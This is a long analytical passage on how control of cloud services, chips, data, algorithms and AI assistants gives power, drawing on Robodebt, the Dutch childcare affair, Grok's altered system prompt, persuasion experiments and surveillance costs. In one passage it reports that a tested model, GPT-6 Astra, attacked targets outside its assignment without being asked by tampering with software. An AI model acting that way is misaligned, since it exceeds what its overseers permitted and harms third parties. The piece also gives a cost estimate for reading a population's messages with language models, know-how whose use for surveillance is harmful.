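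On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. It continued its other work for Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands in August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could therefore end its own part in the surveillance, but a customer able to move to another large provider could probably continue it.

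Ukraine's army had no comparable alternative to Starlink in 2022. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Elon Musk had told staff to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Troops lost communications, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine retook the town that November. People familiar with the matter said Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

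This episode is often confused with one near Crimea, where Musk says coverage had never been on and he refused a Ukrainian request to activate it for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters later reported, in February 2025, that American negotiators who wanted access to Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk called that report false. The evidence for both the shutdown and the alleged threat comes from unnamed sources, and the company or its owner disputes it.

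Model developers have also excluded whole groups of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not offer its models, wherever those companies operate. The rule has no end date. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Restrictions can also put a developer in conflict with its own government, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

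OpenAI's decision to end access to its models in Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, was related to Cursor's purchase in 2026 by SpaceX, a competitor that develops the Grok models. OpenAI announced the plan on 28 August and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. This gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, whereas Nayara appears to have had no warning. Cursor's users could switch to other models, but those who preferred OpenAI's would have to use a different program.

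### When developers hold back their strongest models

A developer can also keep a new model's most dangerous abilities from nearly everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

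The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29 percent of runs, according to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. Google also restricted initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model.

A safety restriction still gives the developer power over those it leaves out. A hospital that cannot use the strongest model to find flaws in its systems depends on the developer, or on someone it has approved, to find them first. The restriction is easier to defend if outsiders can check the evidence for it and organisations with a good reason for access can appeal.

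### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China can each cut the other off from something it needs for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. China controls much of the supply of minerals further up the supply chain. It processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and produces about 99 percent of its primary gallium, which goes into some chips. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply.

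A higher price does little harm by itself. *Artificial Intelligence* explains this with the input's share of a product's total cost:

θ = p × x / C

An input's share of a product's cost is θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the quantity used in each unit of the product, and C is the cost of making a unit. A small percentage rise in p raises C by θ times that percentage. Suppose gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold and the maker uses the same amount, the chip costs only 0.9 percent more to make. But if the maker can't get gallium, it can't make the chip. Governments that want to protect themselves therefore need stockpiles and other suppliers much more than they need price controls.

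China used its position more openly in April 2025, when it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. In July the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and the US commerce secretary linked this to the negotiations over magnets. Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip, which reduced the value of the concession. That October China announced much wider controls. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend them for a year, along with an American rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

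Both sides have leverage, and their demands and concessions are documented. Their threats take effect at different speeds. Chips a Chinese company already owns will run for years after sales stop, while a car factory uses up its magnets in weeks or months. China's advantage comes mostly from its refineries, since gallium is a by-product of refining common aluminium ores. Other countries could build their own refineries, but would have to keep them open when Chinese supplies became cheap again.

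### Can users fall back on open-weight models?

A downloaded open-weight model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or the developer's home government imposes sanctions. The best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. This figure covers only one platform's customers, but it shows that many developers find these models good enough for real work.

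If the estimate is right, most customers have a good alternative, so a closed developer gains little leverage by threatening to withdraw its model. A company that summarises documents would lose little by switching to a model a few months older. The lag matters more to someone defending a computer network against attackers who have the newest model, because a few months may decide who finds a flaw first.

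Users still need somewhere to run the model. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes of memory. A standard Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need at least seven chips, and in practice a server with eight, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much smaller models can run on a laptop but are less capable. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

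Most people who use large open-weight models rent computing, often from the same cloud companies that host the closed models. A large organisation can avoid this by buying its own servers before a dispute begins. It would also need a source of newer models, because its copy does not improve and the developer has no duty to publish another.

Openness also creates safety risks. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, the restrictions on a model like Astra delay the spread of its abilities by about that long. This short lag protects users from a developer's pressure, but it also leaves defenders little time to repair their systems. The wider choice is probably worth the risk for ordinary uses, which are far more numerous, but supporters of openness need to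 explain why it is worth it for models that can cause serious harm.

### Europe's search for other suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Cybernews, and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court have made European governments more eager to find alternatives. The court confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. The replacement was not finished in 2026. The court's draft budget for 2027 allocates more than a million euros to keep its IT running, including the move away from American services, and another 140,000 euros for advice on the move, according to CNews, a Russian trade outlet relaying the state news agency TASS (*Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США*,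 2026).

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Customers can be required to give no more than two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. These rules help customers who choose to leave and have another provider ready, but they do much less for customers whose provider has to stop work at once because of sanctions.

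American companies have responded with promises. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft would defend government customers in US courts, and that some of its services could run for a time without connecting to the company. He argued that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that buys so much of its technology. The committee's chair replied that the Americans had been "threatening to invade Greenland". Local data centres and contracts make a sudden cut-off harder, but Microsoft would still have to obey a valid order from an American court.

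The European Commission announced a 20-billion-euro fund in 2025 for a few very large AI data centres. European developers could train models there under European control, but the centres would still need advanced chips, and Europe has no large maker of those.

A European supplier may also withdraw its services because it fears US sanctions. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court, reportedly for this reason (CNews, *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом*, 2026). The EU's blocking statute allows it to forbid European firms to obey particular foreign sanctions. If the EU did so, a firm that also needs American customers, banks or software would have to disobey either the EU or the United States.

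## What power comes from deciding how algorithms interpret people and events?

A service can give its operator power even while it keeps running. If a tax office's software marks a parent as a likely fraudster, or millions of people read a chatbot's account of what a war is about, people may act on that interpretation even if it is wrong. Institutions use algorithms to judge people, for instance to decide who has been overpaid and who may borrow, and people use them to understand the world through AI assistants, search summaries and social media feeds.

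### How a record becomes a debt

An institution starts with a record, such as a person's income for the year. A rule or a model turns the record into a score or a warning flag. An official or the software itself then uses the score or flag to stop a benefit, refuse a loan or demand money back. The person can object if she finds out about the decision and knows what to dispute.

Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. An institution reverses this when it treats an automated flag as proof until the person flagged disproves it. She then has to find old payslips or receipts, and may have to pay or go without while she looks.

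Australia's Robodebt scheme misjudged the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the average with the income the person had reported. For example, a woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and bill her for money she didn't owe.

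Robodebt used simple averaging, not modern AI. The royal commission that investigated it called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" (preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The harm came from applying the method on a huge scale and leaving people to disprove the results. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips that were years old. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. The government sometimes passed their debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention the penalties for not paying.

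*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government that took office in 2022 has said there were more than 500,000 victims. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

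*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the public was criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Litigation forced the change, and the Federal Court declared one recipient's debt invalid that month. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. Evidence from the royal commission then allowed the victims to reopen their claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, most of it cancelled or refunded debts. The scheme's promoters had expected it to recover A$1.7 billion.

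### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare allowance, and sent the riskiest ones to an official for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received the score without an explanation of what had raised it.

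The model was used to select parents for checks, but a much cruder rule determined how much they had to repay for a mistake. Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused them an affordable payment plan. Investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used. The model was only one cause of the affair, and some families would have lost their allowance even without the model.

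Early estimates suggested that about 26,000 parents had been harmed. Many more later applied for compensation, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but it took persistent work by journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for the families to expose the scale of the affair. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for unlawfully using data on nationality.

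### AI reviews of medical treatment

In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a six-year trial called WISeR. Technology companies in six states use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as nerve stimulator implants, before Medicare pays for them. A doctor must show from the patient's records that the treatment meets Medicare's rules. Software helps check the records, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request.

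The companies earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent, so they have a financial reason to refuse, although Medicare also adjusts their pay for the quality of their work. This incentive doesn't prove that patients are losing treatment they need, but Medicare could find out by checking how many refusals doctors challenge and how many of those it reverses. The requirement for a clinician is a stronger safeguard than Robodebt had, if the clinician has enough time and information to disagree with the software.

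### What models learn from state media

The owner of a chatbot or a feed can gain power over people without using threats or demands as leverage. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never resist. A reader who accepts a slanted account of a dispute may come to agree with whoever slanted it.

The earliest opportunity to slant an AI assistant is in its training data. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. A government that publishes large numbers of its own articles online can therefore influence a model it neither owns nor regulates.

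*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, contain long passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matching documents.

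The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Extra training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time, against about half the time for questions that did not concern China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models also tended to give more favourable answers about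 governments with tighter control of the media. This is only a correlation, and the researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reran the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern.

Governments probably have more influence over web data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, the language of a Muslim minority that the Chinese government has persecuted.

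### What developers teach models to refuse

After initial training, a developer teaches the model to behave as an assistant. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question and people rank them. The developer then adjusts the model to produce the kind of answer they ranked highly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that somebody must first decide which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Developers can also add filters that block a question or change an answer before the user sees it.

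A government can dictate some of these choices. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. One Chinese model said that Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

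Chinese training data alone could produce some of these gaps, but Pan and Xu give two reasons to doubt that it explains them all. The Chinese models refused much more often than the American ones even when asked in English, and the difference was much smaller on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four, was released before the rules took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate. The study doesn't prove the law caused the refusals. The evidence for outright falsehoods is weaker than for refusals, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about as often as the American models did.

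### Hidden instructions and ranking

A *system prompt* is the instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, usually without showing them to the user. Changing it takes minutes and requires no new training. On 14 May 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering questions about baseball, video games and a dog show with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted.

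The next day xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 a.m. The change, which bypassed the company's review process, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok had instructions to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

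This account comes from the company and does not settle who wanted the change, but it shows that one person could alter what a widely used assistant told the public. Users noticed quickly because the remarks appeared in answers to unrelated questions. A change that affected only answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

Ranking gives similar power to whoever runs a search engine or a feed, because people rarely read far beyond the first few results. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Users who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party felt about two points warmer towards its supporters on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points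 colder. An AI assistant that searches the web combines ranking with rewriting, because it picks a few sources and may give the user only its own summary of them.

### How far conversations change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

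The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by about 12 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it information about the user added less than one point. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that only the richest companies will have persuasive AI. Adding a reward model, which picked the most persuasive of several replies, raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 to 9 points. A version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, had about the same effect. Many organisations could therefore run a persuasive chatbot, but few already reach millions of people.

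*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its advantage over those who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with about 12 at human speed. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

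Another of the experiments measured behaviour by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

### Do the effects survive outside the laboratory?

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

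Persuading people is also harder outside the experiments. The participants were paid to hold a sustained conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes in the debating experiments. Most voters would leave a chatbot that tried to persuade them for that long, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. But many people consult an assistant every week, so a small effect could recur. The experiments don't show whether repeated effects add up, so we can't estimate the effect over a year by multiplying 1.9 points by the number of conversations.

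Competition also makes it harder for a developer to steer opinion. Timoneda tested six assistants in 7,500 conversations with scripted users who differed only in their politics. On abortion, GPT leaned towards each user's view, while Grok agreed only with conservatives. Gemma refused to take a position, and Claude mostly refused but answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time. Five of the six kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed. A user who distrusts one assistant can therefore find another that behaves differently.

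However, she can only do so if she suspects a problem, and most people have little reason to ask a second assistant the same question. Many keep the assistant that comes with their phone or browser. Different assistants can also repeat the same source. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, about 356,000 times by March 2026. Someone who avoids Grok may still read its account of events in another company's answer. Shared training data has a similar effect, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic described the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

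Competition between AI developers protects people best when one owner slants answers about a well-known dispute, because people can easily find other answers. It protects them less when the slant comes from training text that all developers use. It hardly protects users in China from censorship, because domestic services must all follow the same rules and the government has blocked ChatGPT since 2023.

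Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain power by choosing which positions the best models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to those models. Developers already make such choices when they set rules for what their models refuse to do. The idea that a developer will use these choices to decide an election is only a forecast.

### What notice, explanation and appeal achieved

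Australians could challenge a Robodebt at a tribunal, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using the method for everyone else. The class action gave the victims more leverage because the government had to answer hundreds of thousands of claims at once. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court for benefit cases upheld the strict repayment rule for years. Until the court changed its position in October 2019, an independent appeal could not help the parents whom the rule was ruining.

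Few people appeal a refusal. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of the requests for treatment that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023. The insurers reversed about 82 percent of the denials that were appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, but these figures suggest that many people accept a refusal they could have overturned.

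An explanation gives a person something specific to challenge. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. When it allows them, it generally requires that people be able to contest the decision and have a human review it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

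A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025, after she had litigated for years, the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

Users of an assistant have no similar remedy for a slanted answer, because they receive no decision to appeal and usually no notice that anything has changed. After the Grok incident, xAI published its system prompts, which gave outsiders some notice. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) used the published prompts to trace several changes in one week of July 2025, including an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for detecting ideological instructions from a model's answers alone. The method gave promising results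 on Grok 4's real prompt and on a version the researchers rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

Publishing a model's prompt doesn't reveal the other ways its developer can steer it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. An xAI co-founder replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to disclose its other controls as well.

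## How does mass data collection make control cheaper?

A government that wants to put pressure on particular people has to find them first. It may already hold the records it needs, or it may monitor a network hub they pass through (Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect), but it still has to read them. For most of history, the cost of paying people to read records limited how many people a government could follow. Computers have removed much of that cost, though not the cost of collecting the records or acting on them.

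### From a train ticket to a police visit

An institution first collects records, such as hotel registrations, card payments or messages. It then links them to one person through an identity number, phone number or face. Officials or software search the linked records and rank the people who seem to matter most. Somebody then acts, for example by questioning or arresting them.

China's police built the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, to monitor residents. A local platform holds each resident's photo, identity number, address and household members. A second database lists people whom the police consider a threat to stability. Hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices have terminals that scan identity cards. If a listed petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local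 police, who send officers to stop the journey. A local official in Sichuan described this procedure to Xu, who reports it in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020).

That alert needs only the identity number, so nobody has to read anything. But until recently, a person had to read or listen to letters and conversations to know what they meant. Keyword searches helped, but a search for "protest" misses people who use a code word and finds many who only mention a protest in passing. A language model can summarise a conversation, note who suggested a meeting and rank thousands of such summaries for an official to review.

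### The price of reading everyone's words

If a government collected 10,000 words a day from each of 10 million people, it would need about 870,000 full-time readers to read them all. At 240 words a minute, a reader needs about 42 minutes for one person's daily words and can cover 11 or 12 people in an eight-hour day.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 10,000 English words make about 13,000 tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, the cost is

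13,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0013 per person a day

$0.0013 × 10,000,000 people × 365 days ≈ $4.7 million a year

In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. It charged $0.40 per million tokens for text the model wrote, so a daily note of 100 tokens on each person would add only about $150,000 a year. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens in late 2025 for text sent to Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. At that price, the cost of reading would rise to about $237 million a year, or $24 per person. Prices change often, and every ten cents per million tokens adds $4.7 million a year to the cost of reading.

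The calculation leaves out what are probably the most expensive parts. The government has to obtain the messages, which encryption can prevent, and it has to transcribe calls, store everything, check for errors and pay the police who act on the results. It also needs either a developer willing to sell the service for this purpose or its own chips and an open-weight model. Reading the messages has become cheap, but the calculation is not evidence that any government reads 10 million people's messages this way.

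### The Stasi's staff and China's informants

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and about 173,000 unofficial informants. Together they made up roughly one in 63 East Germans. A much-repeated figure of one in 6.5 includes an estimate of occasional informers and is far less certain. Even if every full-time employee had done nothing but read, they could have read 10,000 words a day from each person in less than a tenth of the population.

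China's domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, or one for every 14,000 people, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). At the Stasi's ratio, it would need 8.4 million. However, China also relies on ordinary people as informants. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates in China Leadership Monitor that they make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, not counting the more specialised informants the police recruit. The Stasi's informants made up about the same share of East Germany's population.

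Pei concludes that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation, and that technology has many blind spots. China and East Germany are hard to compare exactly, because China's roughly two million uniformed police and its local officials share work that the Stasi did itself, and informants in one country may do much less than those in the other. Still, China has saved mainly on full-time secret police, and the figures don't support the idea that software has replaced informants.

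Rulers also have political reasons to rely less on informants and secret police. Xu points out that informants damage trust between citizens, and that a large secret police force may itself threaten the ruler. Cameras don't require people to inform on their friends, but people may still resent them. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) use two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents in China to argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether they know the state intends to use it to control them.

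### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether surveillance technology helps the Chinese government prevent protest. The study used a database of events in the news to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and collected about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. It compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

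When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so the economists also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, and found a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38. But that method includes a random step, and when they repeated it 100 times, the median effect was 0.24.

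Testing whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again. Some weather makes unrest more likely when there is already unrest elsewhere in China, and they tested whether it had less effect in prefectures that had bought more facial recognition. The effect was about a quarter weaker where past purchases were one standard deviation higher. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together weakened it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks didn't weaken it either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect local governments that like new technology and also govern well.

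The estimate of a quarter is fairly fragile. In two of the four versions of the test, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Contracts also don't show how the police used what they bought. News reports may miss unrest that censors suppressed, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. There seems to be no independent replication. The economists do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

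They also found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that the technology replaces some police labour.

### More for the police, less for welfare

Xu studied how an earlier stage of Chinese surveillance affected public spending. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to keep everyone fairly satisfied, for example with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them may be cheaper than keeping everyone satisfied.

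About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. Security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the early prefectures, depending on the method. Welfare spending kept growing there, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than in the later prefectures.

The second phase added street cameras. Xu used a US congressional commission's database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties that were first to try the cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than the others. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled, but from a very low level. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide.

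The evidence on arrests and security budgets is stronger than the evidence on public services. The number of hospital beds grew more slowly in counties with the cameras, but there was no clear change in the number of school pupils or welfare centres. Harvests also fell behind, which Xu interprets as a sign of weaker support for farming. But the counties with early cameras may have been turning into cities faster.

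If Xu is right, surveillance made control cheaper overall, even though police budgets grew because the police could identify more people to follow and arrest. The government saved money on keeping everyone else content. Surveillance would then also hurt people who had never thought of protesting, because their welfare and services would grow more slowly.

### Health codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022, four small banks in China's Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. China's COVID app gave everyone a coloured code that they had to show to enter public places. That June, depositors' codes began turning red, although according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine, red codes were only for infected people and their close contacts.

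*Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the bank depositors' complaints on 15 June. A week later, Zhengzhou's anti-corruption authority confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom only 446 were in the city. The other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Neither infection nor a visit to the city explains those 871 red codes, so the officials must have been able to match the banks' customers with users of the health app.

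The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reports that the authorities punished five people for changing the codes. Two officials in the city's epidemic headquarters had "decided without authorisation" to make the change, according to an official statement quoted by Asia Financial. Those who carried it out included an official responsible for "stability maintenance" and a manager at a local data company. It is unclear whether anyone more senior knew. Sixth Tone reported that some depositors' codes were still turning red the following month.

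In this documented case, officials took data collected for one purpose and used it for another, at almost no cost. China had already paid for the app and for the guards who checked codes at every entrance, so five people could restrict the movements of more than a thousand. The depositors found out because they could see their own codes and compare them. A secret list would have been much harder to discover.

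### US tax records and deportation

In March 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another. The order's stated aims were to reduce waste and duplication and to detect fraud. Immigration enforcement soon became an important use of shared data.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed that year to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement. ICE asked for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people and received 47,289 records, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

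Congress restricted the sharing of tax records after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, when President Nixon's administration abused them. An agency investigating a non-tax crime may obtain a person's address from the IRS, but it must make a valid request about that particular person and supply an address it already has for them. The IRS accepted requests with any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. It also processed requests that gave the address as "not provided", and ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million people it asked about, according to Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026).

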